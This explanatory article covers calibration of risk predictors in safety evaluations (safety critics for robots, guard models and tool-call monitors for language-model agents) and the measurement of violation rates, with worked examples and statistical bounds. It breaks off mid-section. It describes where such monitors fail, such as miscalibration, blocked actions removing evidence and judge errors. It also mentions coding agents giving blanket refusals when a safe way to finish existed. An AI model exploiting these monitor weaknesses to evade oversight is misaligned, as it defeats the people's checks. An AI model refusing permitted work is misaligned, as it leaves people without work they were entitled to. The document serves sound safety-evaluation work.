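# Logging and calibration in safety evaluations: measuring violation rates and predicted risk during training

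## What does it mean for a risk prediction to be calibrated?

A risk predictor is a model that estimates how likely an action is to break a safety rule. Developers add these models to robots, chatbots and software agents, usually so that the system can withhold an action when its estimated risk is high. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often actions actually break rules. For example, about one in ten actions with an estimated risk of 10% should break a rule. Checking calibration during training requires recording the estimates and what followed them. No single published standard specifies how to keep this record, so developers have to draw on forecast verification (checking weather forecasts against the weather), safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error under safety constraints) and work on how to report AI evaluations.

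A robot that carries boxes through a warehouse might be trained under the rule that it must not collide with anything. At each step, its state is its current sensor readings, and its policy, usually a trained neural network, picks an action. For a language-model agent, the state is the text so far, the action might be a tool call such as sending an email, and the rule might forbid sending customer data outside the company. An episode is one run from start to end, and a violation is an event that breaks the rule. Given a state s and an action a, the risk predictor estimates q(s,a), the probability of a violation within a fixed number of coming steps, called the horizon. The policy and predictor both change during training, so developers periodically save a copy of both, called a checkpoint.

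### Where risk predictors occur

Roboticists usually call such a model a safety critic. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one alongside the policy for simulated navigation, a four-legged walker and a five-fingered hand. Their critic estimates the chance of future failure for a state–action pair, giving less weight to distant failures, and the system rejects actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies the idea to whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. On its map, the critic gives high violation probabilities to manoeuvres that lead into a military zone or, in school hours, past a school. The critic therefore identifies risky manoeuvres, but this doesn't show whether those given a probability of 0.8 lead to violations 80% of the time.

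Many critics do not output a probability. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that the critics commonly used in robotics learn surrogate values, such as distance from danger, that do not correspond to the actual chance of staying safe. Such a score has to be converted into a probability before anyone can check its calibration.

For language models the nearest equivalent is the guard model, a second model that classifies a user's request or the main model's answer as safe or unsafe. Companies use guards as filters before and after an answer, while researchers use them to score attacks and evaluate other models (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Reconstructed*). Newer guards classify actions as well as text. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each tool call of an agent, and the monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) computes a risk score for a whole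 plan of tool calls before any of them runs. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a half-written answer will turn out unsafe. For a training target, they have the language model finish the same opening 16 times and take the share of endings that a judge model rates unsafe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is one proposal for a more general harm predictor that would gate an agent's actions.

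### The definition

Calibration is older than machine learning, and the standard illustration is still rain. In the version that Gopalan and Hu (2025) give in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. For a risk predictor the same condition reads:

P(violation within the horizon | q(s,a) = p) = p, for every value p that the predictor outputs.

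Risk predictions are calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the pairs with predicted risk p end in a violation. Statisticians have many competing notions of calibration, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) shows that many of them coincide for yes-or-no outcomes, so this definition is enough.

A calibrated prediction is useful in practice because a user can take it at face value. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, someone loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. The sensible rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. This rule is still optimal for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, even if a better forecaster could have known more.

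Calibration is a property of groups of pairs, so it guarantees nothing about any single pair. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster can give 60% for tomorrow and another 30% without contradiction, because each averages over a different set of days. Calibration also doesn't require any knowledge of the situation. A predictor that outputs the base rate (the overall frequency of violations) for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two actions. A risk predictor therefore needs to be calibrated and also to separate riskier actions from safer ones. Meteorologists call these two qualities "reliability" and "resolution". The guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines reliability as the agreement between forecast and observed values, and resolution as the ability to sort events into groups with different frequencies.

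Calibration also holds only relative to a population of pairs, and an agent's policy helps produce that population. A robot that keeps to the walls meets different states from one that cuts across the floor. A predictor that is calibrated at one checkpoint may therefore be miscalibrated at the next, even if the predictor itself hasn't changed. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe this problem for a simulated four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. As the policy improved, failures became rare, and the critic's training data risked drifting towards safe examples until it no longer covered earlier kinds of failure. They keep a separate store of unsafe examples and mix them into every training batch at a fixed ratio, which they expect to help maintain calibration. However, a critic trained on batches with far more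 failures than the robot really has may learn to overstate the risk. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing the critic's predictions with outcomes in their natural proportions.

### A running example

Suppose developers test one checkpoint of an agent by running 1,000 episodes. They take one state–action pair from each episode, record the predicted risk, and note whether a violation follows within 50 steps. Taking only one pair per episode avoids counting the same violation more than once. In this example, the predictor outputs only four different values.

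| Predicted risk | Pairs | Violations | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% |

The base rate is 6.6% of pairs. On these counts, the predictor is exactly right when it outputs 0.10 and wrong at its other outputs. Violations are twice as common as predicted where it outputs 0.01, and much less common than predicted where it outputs 0.80. It is still informative, because the observed frequency rises from each group to the next. A predictor that output 0.066 for all 1,000 pairs would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but could not tell the safest 800 pairs from the most dangerous 30.

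### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that a system with a risk predictor "works" may mean that the system rarely violates its rule. They may mean that the predictor's numbers match the frequencies. Or they may mean that both of these hold in new conditions, outside the test. Each can be true while the other two are false, as a two-line example about the warehouse robot shows:

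The building is empty at night, when a collision follows 10 of 1,000 pairs, and crowded during the day, when a collision follows 300 of 1,000. For every pair, predictor L outputs 0.01 and predictor H outputs 0.30.

When the robot is tested at night with predictor H, collisions are rare but the predictions are thirty times too high. By day, H's predictions are exactly right, but the robot is plainly unsafe. So whichever shift is used to test H, the robot will not be both safe and calibrated on the other. With predictor L, collisions are common by day and the predictions are far too low, but at night collisions are rare and the predictions are perfectly calibrated. A robot can therefore fail on both safety and calibration in the test and still succeed on both in new conditions. Testing L only at night is the worrying case, because neither problem would appear until the robot worked by day.

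*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) compares a hazard critic's classification of actions as feasible or infeasible with what happened during evaluation. On two of the tasks, no violations occurred, so there were no unsafe steps from which to compute the share that the critic had classified as feasible. Across the tasks where this share could be computed, the critic had wrongly classified a non-negligible fraction of unsafe steps as feasible. A run without violations is good evidence about the policy's safety, but it doesn't show how well the critic would recognize a dangerous action.

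People tend to confuse how well a guard model sorts safe from unsafe content with how well it is calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks. On prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, a guard called WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are justified.) On the same prompts, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 34.9 percentage points. That guard might be good enough for someone who needs only a yes or no, but not for someone who wants to act differently at 5% and at 50% risk.

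A predictor's probabilities can become less accurate in new conditions even when violations do not become more common. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based predictor on a small physical car driven round an indoor track. The predictor estimated whether the car would be close enough to its proper line up to 50 steps later. In normal light, 52.5% of the frames counted as safe, compared with 63.4% in the dark, but the predictor's uncorrected probabilities were off by an average of 36.5 percentage points in the dark. A model can also rank cases well when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. On 13 data sets that the models had not trained on, they still ranked right decisions above wrong ones well, but even the best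 calibrated model was off by about 20 percentage points.

### Why a final score is not enough

Meteorologists agreed early about what evidence a calibration claim needs. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) bases the whole subject on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, or how often each forecast value occurs together with each outcome. The running example has eight such counts, the numbers of violations and non-violations for each of the four predicted values. Calibration is a property of these counts, and most summaries of them omit the information needed to check it.

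The simplest summary compares averages. If the predictor were calibrated, the 1,000 pairs should have produced 8 + 12 + 15 + 24 = 59 violations, and 66 occurred. The difference is small because larger errors partly cancel. The lowest group had 8 more violations than predicted, the group at 0.30 had 5 more, and the group at 0.80 had 6 fewer. A report giving only the mean predicted risk of 5.9% and the observed rate of 6.6% would hide these errors and make the predictor look nearly perfect.

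Accuracy doesn't measure calibration either. If every prediction above 0.5 counts as a forecast of a violation, the predictor is right on 940 of the 1,000 pairs. Forecasting "no violation" every time would be right on 934. Changing every 0.80 to 0.99 would make the calibration much worse but leave the accuracy at 94.0%. Scores that respond to the probabilities, such as the average squared error, reflect both calibration and how unpredictable the outcomes are. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) note in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the squared error of a perfectly calibrated predictor need not shrink to zero, however large the sample. A poor score alone therefore doesn't show whether the predictor is bad or the outcomes are hard to predict.

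Stored rows also allow checks that nobody thought of at the time. Suppose that half of the 120 pairs at 0.10 came from empty aisles and had no violations, while the other half came from busy crossings and had all 12. The group would look perfectly calibrated, although the real risk was zero in the aisles and 20% at the crossings. The forecasters' guide warns that a pooled sample can hide such differences in performance and lean towards the most common conditions. If each row records where it came from, an analyst can split the group and check calibration in each place.

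The method needs a lot of data. Brooks, of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, stresses that the number of frequencies to estimate grows quickly, especially when comparing two forecasters on the same cases. One predictor with four output values and a yes-or-no outcome requires seven independent frequencies. Two such predictors require 4 × 4 × 2 − 1 = 31, and some combinations of predictions and outcome will rarely occur.

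Item-level results take little storage space. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run already produces these results, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregate score. Its public archive holds more than 10.7 million such responses, so keeping them is feasible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 16 sources that claim a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had released the per-item outputs that an outsider would need to recheck the claim. For a benchmark of a few thousand items, those outputs would fill a few megabytes. The counts in the running example need a thousand rows of two numbers each.

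## What outcome does a risk predictor predict for a state and an action?

Each row of data in the running example holds a predicted risk and an outcome, which is 1 if a violation followed within 50 steps and 0 if not. Developers must decide which event the prediction is about before they can fill in the outcome. This takes some care because most safety critics estimate something other than the chance of a violation within 50 steps.

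### The safety critic's equation

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. An ordinary classifier can learn whether the next state will be unsafe, but the chance of failing at some later point depends on everything the system does in between. They therefore took the method by which reinforcement learning estimates future reward and used it to estimate future failure. (They cite a forerunner from 2005, in which Geibel and Wysotzki added a separate risk estimate to a standard learning algorithm.) Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used the same kind of critic to decide when a robot's ordinary policy should hand over to a second policy, which they had trained to steer away from danger. The equation is:

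Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′,a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If c is 1, the second term is 0 and the risk is 1. The episode ends there, so no violation counts twice. If c is 0, the risk comes from the next pair, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. E is the average over the possible next states and actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the estimate for each step before a violation. Because the policy picks a′, Q_risk is the risk of taking action a now and then following that particular policy.

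At each step the robot takes, developers record the state, the action, whether the state broke the rule, and the next state. To train the critic, they compute the right-hand side of the equation, called the target, from the critic's estimate for the next pair, then adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose γ is 0.99, the current state is safe, and the critic gives 0.30 for this pair and 0.40 for the next. The target is 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396, so training raises the 0.30 estimate. The 0.40 comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called a target network, which keeps the targets from changing abruptly. Over many updates, a collision raises the estimates for progressively earlier pairs that led to it.

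This method trains the critic on every step without waiting for the episode to end. But the training error mostly measures whether the critic's estimates are consistent with each other, so a falling error is weak evidence of calibration. With γ = 1, a critic that gave 0.5 to every state-action pair would have zero error on every step where nothing went wrong and the episode continued. The estimates are compared with real outcomes only on the steps where episodes end.

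### Why a discounted critic is not a probability forecast

If γ is 1, Q_risk is the plain probability of ever breaking the rule, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out. Unfortunately, "ever" is a poor horizon for a machine that keeps running. Jang and colleagues note that the probability of staying safe for an infinite time is typically zero everywhere, unless the system can be made safe with probability 1. A robot with a 0.1% chance of a collision at each step will eventually collide whatever it does now, but its chance of a collision within 50 steps is only 4.9%. A finite horizon keeps the question informative. The probability p_H of a violation within H steps follows a similar recursion, which counts down the remaining steps instead of discounting them:

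p_0(s,a) = c, and p_H(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · E[p_{H−1}(s′,a′)]

The two quantities can differ greatly. The table gives their exact values for a state-action pair that always leads to a violation after a given delay.

| | 1 step later | 10 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_risk with γ = 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Q_risk with γ = 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Q_risk with γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
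| Probability within 50 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with γ = 0.99, the estimate for a violation that is certain to come 50 steps later is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Published critics discount much more steeply. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default γ of 0.7 and rejected actions with an estimate above 0.1. With those settings, even a perfectly trained critic would accept an action that was certain to end in failure seven steps later, since 0.7^7 is about 0.08. That may be acceptable if the robot can still brake at step six, but the 0.08 does not mean an 8% chance of failure.

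Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ for each task, to values between 0.5 and 0.85, looking for the best ratio of successes to violations. When γ was too high, large risk values spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. A low γ is therefore sensible for controlling a robot, but it makes the output depend on how soon a violation would occur as well as how likely it is.

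A discounted critic does give a probability, but of a different event. If the episode had a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at random before each new step, Q_risk would be exactly the probability of a violation before the stop, which would come after 100 steps on average for γ = 0.99 and after about three for γ = 0.7. Real episodes don't end this way, but developers can still test the critic against this definition. If a violation came k steps after a state-action pair, they record γ^k as the outcome instead of 1, then compare the average of these outcomes with the average prediction.

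No formula can convert a critic's value for a single state-action pair into the probability of a violation within 50 steps. A value of 0.61 could mean that a violation is certain to happen 50 steps from now, or that there is about a 62% chance of one at the next step. Developers can instead fit a conversion from data, replacing each score with the frequency of violations among pairs with similar scores. The result is right on average for that population of pairs. Even predictors trained on a fixed horizon may need such a correction. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses camera images to predict the chance that a robot will stay safe for a set number of steps. Its raw predictors were often overconfident when they predicted a chance above one half, and recalibration reduced the error even for long horizons.

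Ju and colleagues also train their 2026 critic on a fixed horizon. They label a moment safe if the simulated four-legged robot doesn't fall within the next H steps. The horizon is called "receding" because this window moves forward with the robot. Of the values of H they tried, 25 steps (half a second) worked best. Longer windows give earlier warning, but they make the critic harder to train and tend to make it over-cautious in unfamiliar conditions. At 50 steps, the robot generally did worse. The best horizon for control may therefore be much shorter than the one a safety evaluator cares about, and a critic that is calibrated at 25 steps may not be calibrated at 500.

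### Critics that overestimate on purpose

Some critics are designed to overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. A weight on this term controls how far the critic overestimates. The robot draws an action and draws again if the estimated risk is above a threshold, for up to 100 rounds. The method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues get a milder overestimate by training two critics and using the higher estimate.

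Ju and colleagues combine several such devices. They train five critics and base the final estimate on the most pessimistic ones. They also draw four out of five training examples from their store of unsafe moments. If the true base rate were the 6.6% of the running example, this rebalancing alone would lead a classifier that fitted the data perfectly to multiply the odds of a violation by about 57, so a state-action pair with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of 36%. A third choice lowers the estimates instead. Falls that come later in the window get less weight, by a factor of 0.95 per step, which would turn a 50% chance of a fall 25 steps later into an estimate of about 22%. The critic is still a good alarm. On flat ground it gave warning about 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for an earlier fall predictor called SafeFall. But there is little reason to expect its outputs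 to match the natural frequency of falls.

An ordinary calibration test is two-sided, so it counts predictions that are either too high or too low as errors. A deliberately conservative critic should fail this test, and if the critic passes, the intended safety margin is missing. The appropriate check is one-sided and tests only that violations are no more common than predicted.

### Labels depend on the policy

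After choosing the event, developers still have to label each state-action pair, and the label depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the warehouse robot turns into a narrow aisle. An early checkpoint drives on too fast and hits a shelf, while a later one slows down, so the true risk of the same state and action has changed.

Old data can therefore mislead a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the training data include episodes from a reckless early policy, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They train the critic on a small store of episodes from the latest policy, which seemed to improve its estimates of failure. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, start with a critic that predicts risk under the policy that produced its original data. Those data are mostly violations, so the critic overestimates risk at first.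 The researchers consider this useful for early caution, and they update the critic as the new policy learns. An evaluation can avoid the problem by running new episodes with each checkpoint and never reusing outcomes from earlier ones.

Developers also have to decide whether "the policy" includes the safety filter. If it does, the filter may later prevent a collision that the action would otherwise have caused. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the behaviour of the combined system, including the recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues also define their critic for the filtered policy, but their implementation draws the next action from the unfiltered policy, because the untrained critic would otherwise reject most safe actions. These choices define different risks, so a checkpoint's record should state which policy the labels are based on.

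For the same reason, a wrong prediction isn't always caused by the critic. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that, on three simulated tasks, the critic had classified the action as feasible at between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. The paper notes that these errors reflect both the critic and the policy's later actions. Some of the actions may have been safe until the policy made a mistake. A predictor should account for such mistakes if it predicts this policy's risk, but it need not if it predicts only whether the action could still be followed safely.

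### Episodes that end before the horizon

Suppose each episode stops after 200 steps and the horizon is 50 steps. For a pair at step 180, developers can observe only 20 of the 50 steps. If a violation occurs in those 20 steps, the label is 1. Otherwise, the label is unknown because the recording stopped too early, which statisticians call censoring.

If an episode ends less than 50 steps after a state-action pair, with no violation, labeling the pair safe or dropping it biases the measured violation rate. Suppose five of 100 pairs at step 180 lead to a violation before their episodes end at step 200. If developers label the other 95 as safe, they measure a rate of 5%, when the true 50-step rate may be 12%. If they drop the 95 as unknown, they measure 100%. The choice of pairs must not depend on what happened next. Developers can either run each episode for 50 steps beyond the last pair they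 score, or score only pairs from the first 150 steps. The second option needs no extra steps, but the results then cover only that part of an episode.

An episode can end early without being censored. If the robot finishes its delivery and switches itself off, no collision can follow, so the correct label is 0. The log must therefore record whether each episode ended with a finished task, a time limit or a simulator crash.

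SafeFall, the predictor that Ju and colleagues used for comparison, labels moments by their place in the recording. Their version labels the first two thirds of a run that ends in a fall as safe, the last 100 milliseconds as unsafe, and the time between as ambiguous. They object that moving either boundary changes which moments count as safe. The same fall could also produce different labels if the recording had started earlier. A predictor trained on such labels may detect falls well, but there is no fixed time horizon over which to check its output.

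### Blocked actions

Blocking actions with high predicted risk removes the evidence needed to check those predictions. In the running example, 30 state-action pairs had a predicted risk of 0.80, and 18 of them led to a violation. If the system had blocked every action above 0.50, nobody would know that 18 of these actions would have led to violations. Worse, a log might mistakenly pair the prediction for a blocked action with the outcome of the action that replaced it. If the robot stopped safely all 30 times, the log would show no violations where the predictions implied 24, and the predictor would appear to overestimate risk far more than it does.

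When the recovery policy takes over, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the action the robot executed, and the ordinary policy on the action that policy had proposed. This is correct, but the resulting data correct underestimates of risk more reliably than overestimates. If the critic underestimates a risk, the robot takes the action and the violation eventually corrects the estimate, but if the critic wrongly puts a safe action above the threshold, the robot never takes it, so the mistake can last.

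In a simulator or sandbox, developers can fix this by computing the predicted risk but letting the system act anyway. If this would cause too many violations, they can let through a random tenth of the actions that the filter would have blocked and count each one ten times in the analysis. Neither method is acceptable for a real robot near people, so a calibration claim from its live data can cover only the actions it was allowed to take.

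The log should also show whether the filter had intervened before each violation, because a count of violations doesn't show whether the critic or the recovery policy failed. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulated task of lifting one block without toppling others, at least 95% of violations happened after the recovery policy had taken control, so the critic had usually detected the risk and the recovery had failed. On a physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles, none of the violations happened after the recovery policy had taken control. The critic's estimate was below the threshold each time, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the weak point.

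### One outcome or many

One outcome can't prove a prediction of 0.30 right or wrong, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Developers can instead group many state-action pairs with similar predictions, as the running example does. They can also return to one exact state many times, taking the same action and letting the policy continue each time. The share of these runs with a violation estimates the probability for that pair.

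Repeated runs can expose errors that grouping hides, such as those in the empty aisles and busy crossings that together made a prediction of 0.10 look perfect. However, they need a simulator that can restore a saved state, and they take a lot of computation. With a true risk of 0.30, the share from 16 runs has a standard error of about 0.11, and with 128 runs it is still about 0.04. To check only whether a group of predictions is right on average, it is generally better to run 1,600 different pairs once each than 100 pairs 16 times each, because this covers more situations.

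### Language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is its context, which is easy to save and restore, so repeating a message or tool call many times is much more practical than repeating a robot's action. Developers also have to restore the agent's environment, so that if the first run deleted a file or sent an email, the second run doesn't start with the file missing or a reply already in the inbox.

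Two long contexts are almost never identical, so it is hard to count how often the same state led to trouble. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore describe each state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. Their monitor is also called ProbGuard, but it is a different system from the guard in the previous section. They count how often the agent moves from each combination of facts to each other one. In their example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from one state, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. From these estimates, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that chance is too low. The counts are easy to check, but every situation with the same facts gets the same risk. If the agent behaves differently after someone interrupts it,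 and no fact records the interruption, the estimate will be wrong whether or not the agent was interrupted.

Huang and colleagues' ProbGuard instead uses repeated runs, with 16 continuations of each opening. An opening is only a few tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so it could still lead to a harmless or a harmful reply. If the judge model labels four of the 16 continuations unsafe, the training target is 0.25, whereas an ordinary data set would have one continuation with a label of 0 or 1. The guard learns to predict the target from the probabilities that the language model gave to its 50 most likely tokens at each step.

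Huang and colleagues then measure the guard's errors against the same kind of target, a probability, rather than against single outcomes. If the true risk is 0.25 and the guard outputs 0.25, its squared error is zero against the probability but would average 0.19 against single outcomes, because each answer turns out either safe or unsafe. The guard's average squared error of 0.014 for one model and data set therefore cannot be compared with scores that other researchers computed from single outcomes.

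The targets also contain sampling noise. Shares based on 16 continuations differed from shares based on 128 by a root mean square of about 0.07, and 3.6% of the openings switched between safe and unsafe when the shares were converted to binary labels. Squaring 0.07 gives 0.005, so roughly a third of the guard's 0.014 error may be noise in the targets. Other guards' errors were several times larger, partly because they were asked about a different event. Many of them were built to classify the text they are given, and here they had to forecast text that didn't exist yet.

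Sampling more continuations reduces the sampling noise but does not correct the judge's errors. On a test set with existing labels, Huang and colleagues' judge caught 94.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If 1% of the continuations of an opening are unsafe, a judge with these error rates would flag 0.944 × 1% + 0.058 × 99%, or about 6.7%, of them. A guard that matched the judge perfectly would then overstate the risk almost sevenfold. The overstatement is worst for rare violations, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms.

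If developers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them by subtracting 0.058 from the flagged share and dividing by 0.886, the difference between the two rates. A flagged share of 10% becomes 4.7%. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the answers being judged, so developers need human labels for a random sample of those answers, not just for a public test set. Even those labels may depend on a disputed definition of "unsafe". On the same test set, GPT-5 flagged 41% of the answers that the existing labels called safe, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39%, which suggests that the models and the annotators were using different definitions. Labeling more answers would not settle which definition the risk predictor should follow.

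## How is a violation rate measured, and how low a rate can a test establish?

A violation rate of 0.1% could describe a fairly safe robot or a dangerous one, depending on whether it is measured per episode or per step. If 0.1% of episodes contain a violation, a warehouse robot that makes fifty deliveries a day has a delivery with a violation about every three weeks. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, a delivery of 200 steps has a 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one, which works out to about nine such deliveries a day.

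### Steps, actions, episodes and training runs

Converting steps to episodes in this way works only if violations fall independently, and they often don't. A robot wedged against a shelf may stay in contact with it for 20 steps. Suppose 1,000 episodes of 200 steps contain 200 unsafe steps in total:

| How the unsafe steps fall | Rate per step | Rate per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 200 episodes | 0.1% | 20% |
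| Independently | 0.1% | about 18% |
| In runs of 20, one run per episode | 0.1% | 1% |

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual totals hide this difference. They propose a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

For a language-model agent, developers must also choose which actions to count. Suppose an agent reads ten files and sends one email in each task, and 5 of its 100 emails break the rule. The violation rate is 5% per email but 0.45% per tool call, and the rate per tool call would fall further if the agent read more files.

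Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually give each unsafe step a penalty, called a cost, and add up the costs over an episode, but they use the total differently. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds a limit. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines it as the share of test episodes with any cost at all. Suppose 50% of a policy's episodes have a cost of 0, 40% have a cost of 10 and 10% have a cost of 100. The average is 14, so the policy is safe by the *CRAX* criterion, but 10% of its episodes exceed a limit of 25 and 50% contain some unsafe behaviour.

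The total number of violations over training reflects the harm done while learning, which the final policy's violation rate doesn't measure. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each method's cost exceeded the limit, averaged over training. When a simulated humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, three of the four methods they compared exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

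The slope of the running total of violations shows the policy's current violation rate. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the total for an unfiltered policy levelled off as the policy learned to avoid violations. An unfiltered agent in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

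### With the blocking filter on and off

The violation rate with the filter on describes what people near the robot would experience, while the rate with it off shows how much the policy depends on the filter. Developers need both rates to tell whether a falling rate means that the policy has improved or that the filter is blocking more actions.

Neither rate is enough alone, because a robot that never moves never hits anything. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore report several other outcomes beside collisions. They ran 600 simulated episodes of each version of their system:

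| Version | Collisions | Task success | Robot stuck | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 18% | 54% | 12% | 0% |
| Policy with filter | 4% | 55% | 17% | 16% |
| Learned ranking of actions, no filter | 9% | 59% | 10% | 0% |
| Random choice of actions, with filter | 7% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| Learned ranking with filter | 3% | 62% | 9% | 14% |

Choosing actions at random with a filter looks better than ranking them without one if only collisions are counted. However, the random version finished about half as many tasks and needed human intervention in 29% of episodes, compared with 16% for the ranked version. Whoever chooses the blocking threshold has to weigh such drawbacks.

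One way to measure safety and usefulness together is to count only the tasks that an agent finishes without a violation. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into a filter on an agent's tool calls, reports this as "safe completion". In its retail tests, the filter raised safe completion from 41.0% to 47.8%, even though the agent passed slightly fewer tasks with the filter (229) than without it (239). Safe completion rose because only 11 of the filtered passes contained a violation, compared with 52 of the unfiltered ones.

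Scoring refusals requires a similar rule. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when the agent had a clear, safe way to finish the task. This rule changed the classification of 233 of 9,308 runs.

### What a test without violations rules out

Suppose a test of n independent episodes finds k violations. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, gives a 95% upper bound by finding the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time. With no violations, the equation is short enough to solve by hand:

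(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for samples of more than 30 patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact formula, which also works for smaller samples and other confidence levels.

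| Episodes with a violation | Upper bound, n = 300 | Upper bound, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.57% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.56% | 0.26% |

A test ten times as long therefore establishes a rate about ten times lower. When violations do occur, developers usually want a lower bound as well. In the running example, with 66 violations in 1,000 pairs, the exact two-sided 95% interval is 5.1% to 8.3%.

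Developers can also use the formula to plan a test. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of episodes contain a violation takes about 3,000 episodes if none occurs. But a robot with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation, so a test that allows none would fail most such robots. A test that allows one violation needs about 4,740 episodes to establish the same limit.

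*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using the upper bound as a conservative estimate of the rate can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose robot A has no violations in 300 episodes and robot B has 15 in 3,000. A's upper bound is 0.99% and B's is 0.77%, so B looks safer by that measure. But if every rate was equally likely beforehand, A's expected rate is 0.33% and B's is about 0.53%. With so little data, A's expected rate depends heavily on the starting assumption, and another common "neutral" assumption puts it at 0.17%. The paper therefore recommends starting from what is already known about the risk. For a robot, that could include the violation rates of earlier checkpoints, although developers would have to justify assuming that the new one behaves similarly.

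### Steps, episodes and seeds

All these bounds assume independent trials, but steps within an episode share a starting point, a layout and often the same mistake. Suppose 300 episodes of 200 steps produce no violations. Treating all 60,000 steps as independent gives an upper bound of 0.005% per step. However, the test can't rule out that 1% of episodes contain a violation. If each of those episodes had a run of 20 unsafe steps, the rate would be 0.1% per step, twenty times the calculated bound.

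The same mistake makes intervals too narrow when violations do occur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For steps grouped into episodes, the calculation is essentially:

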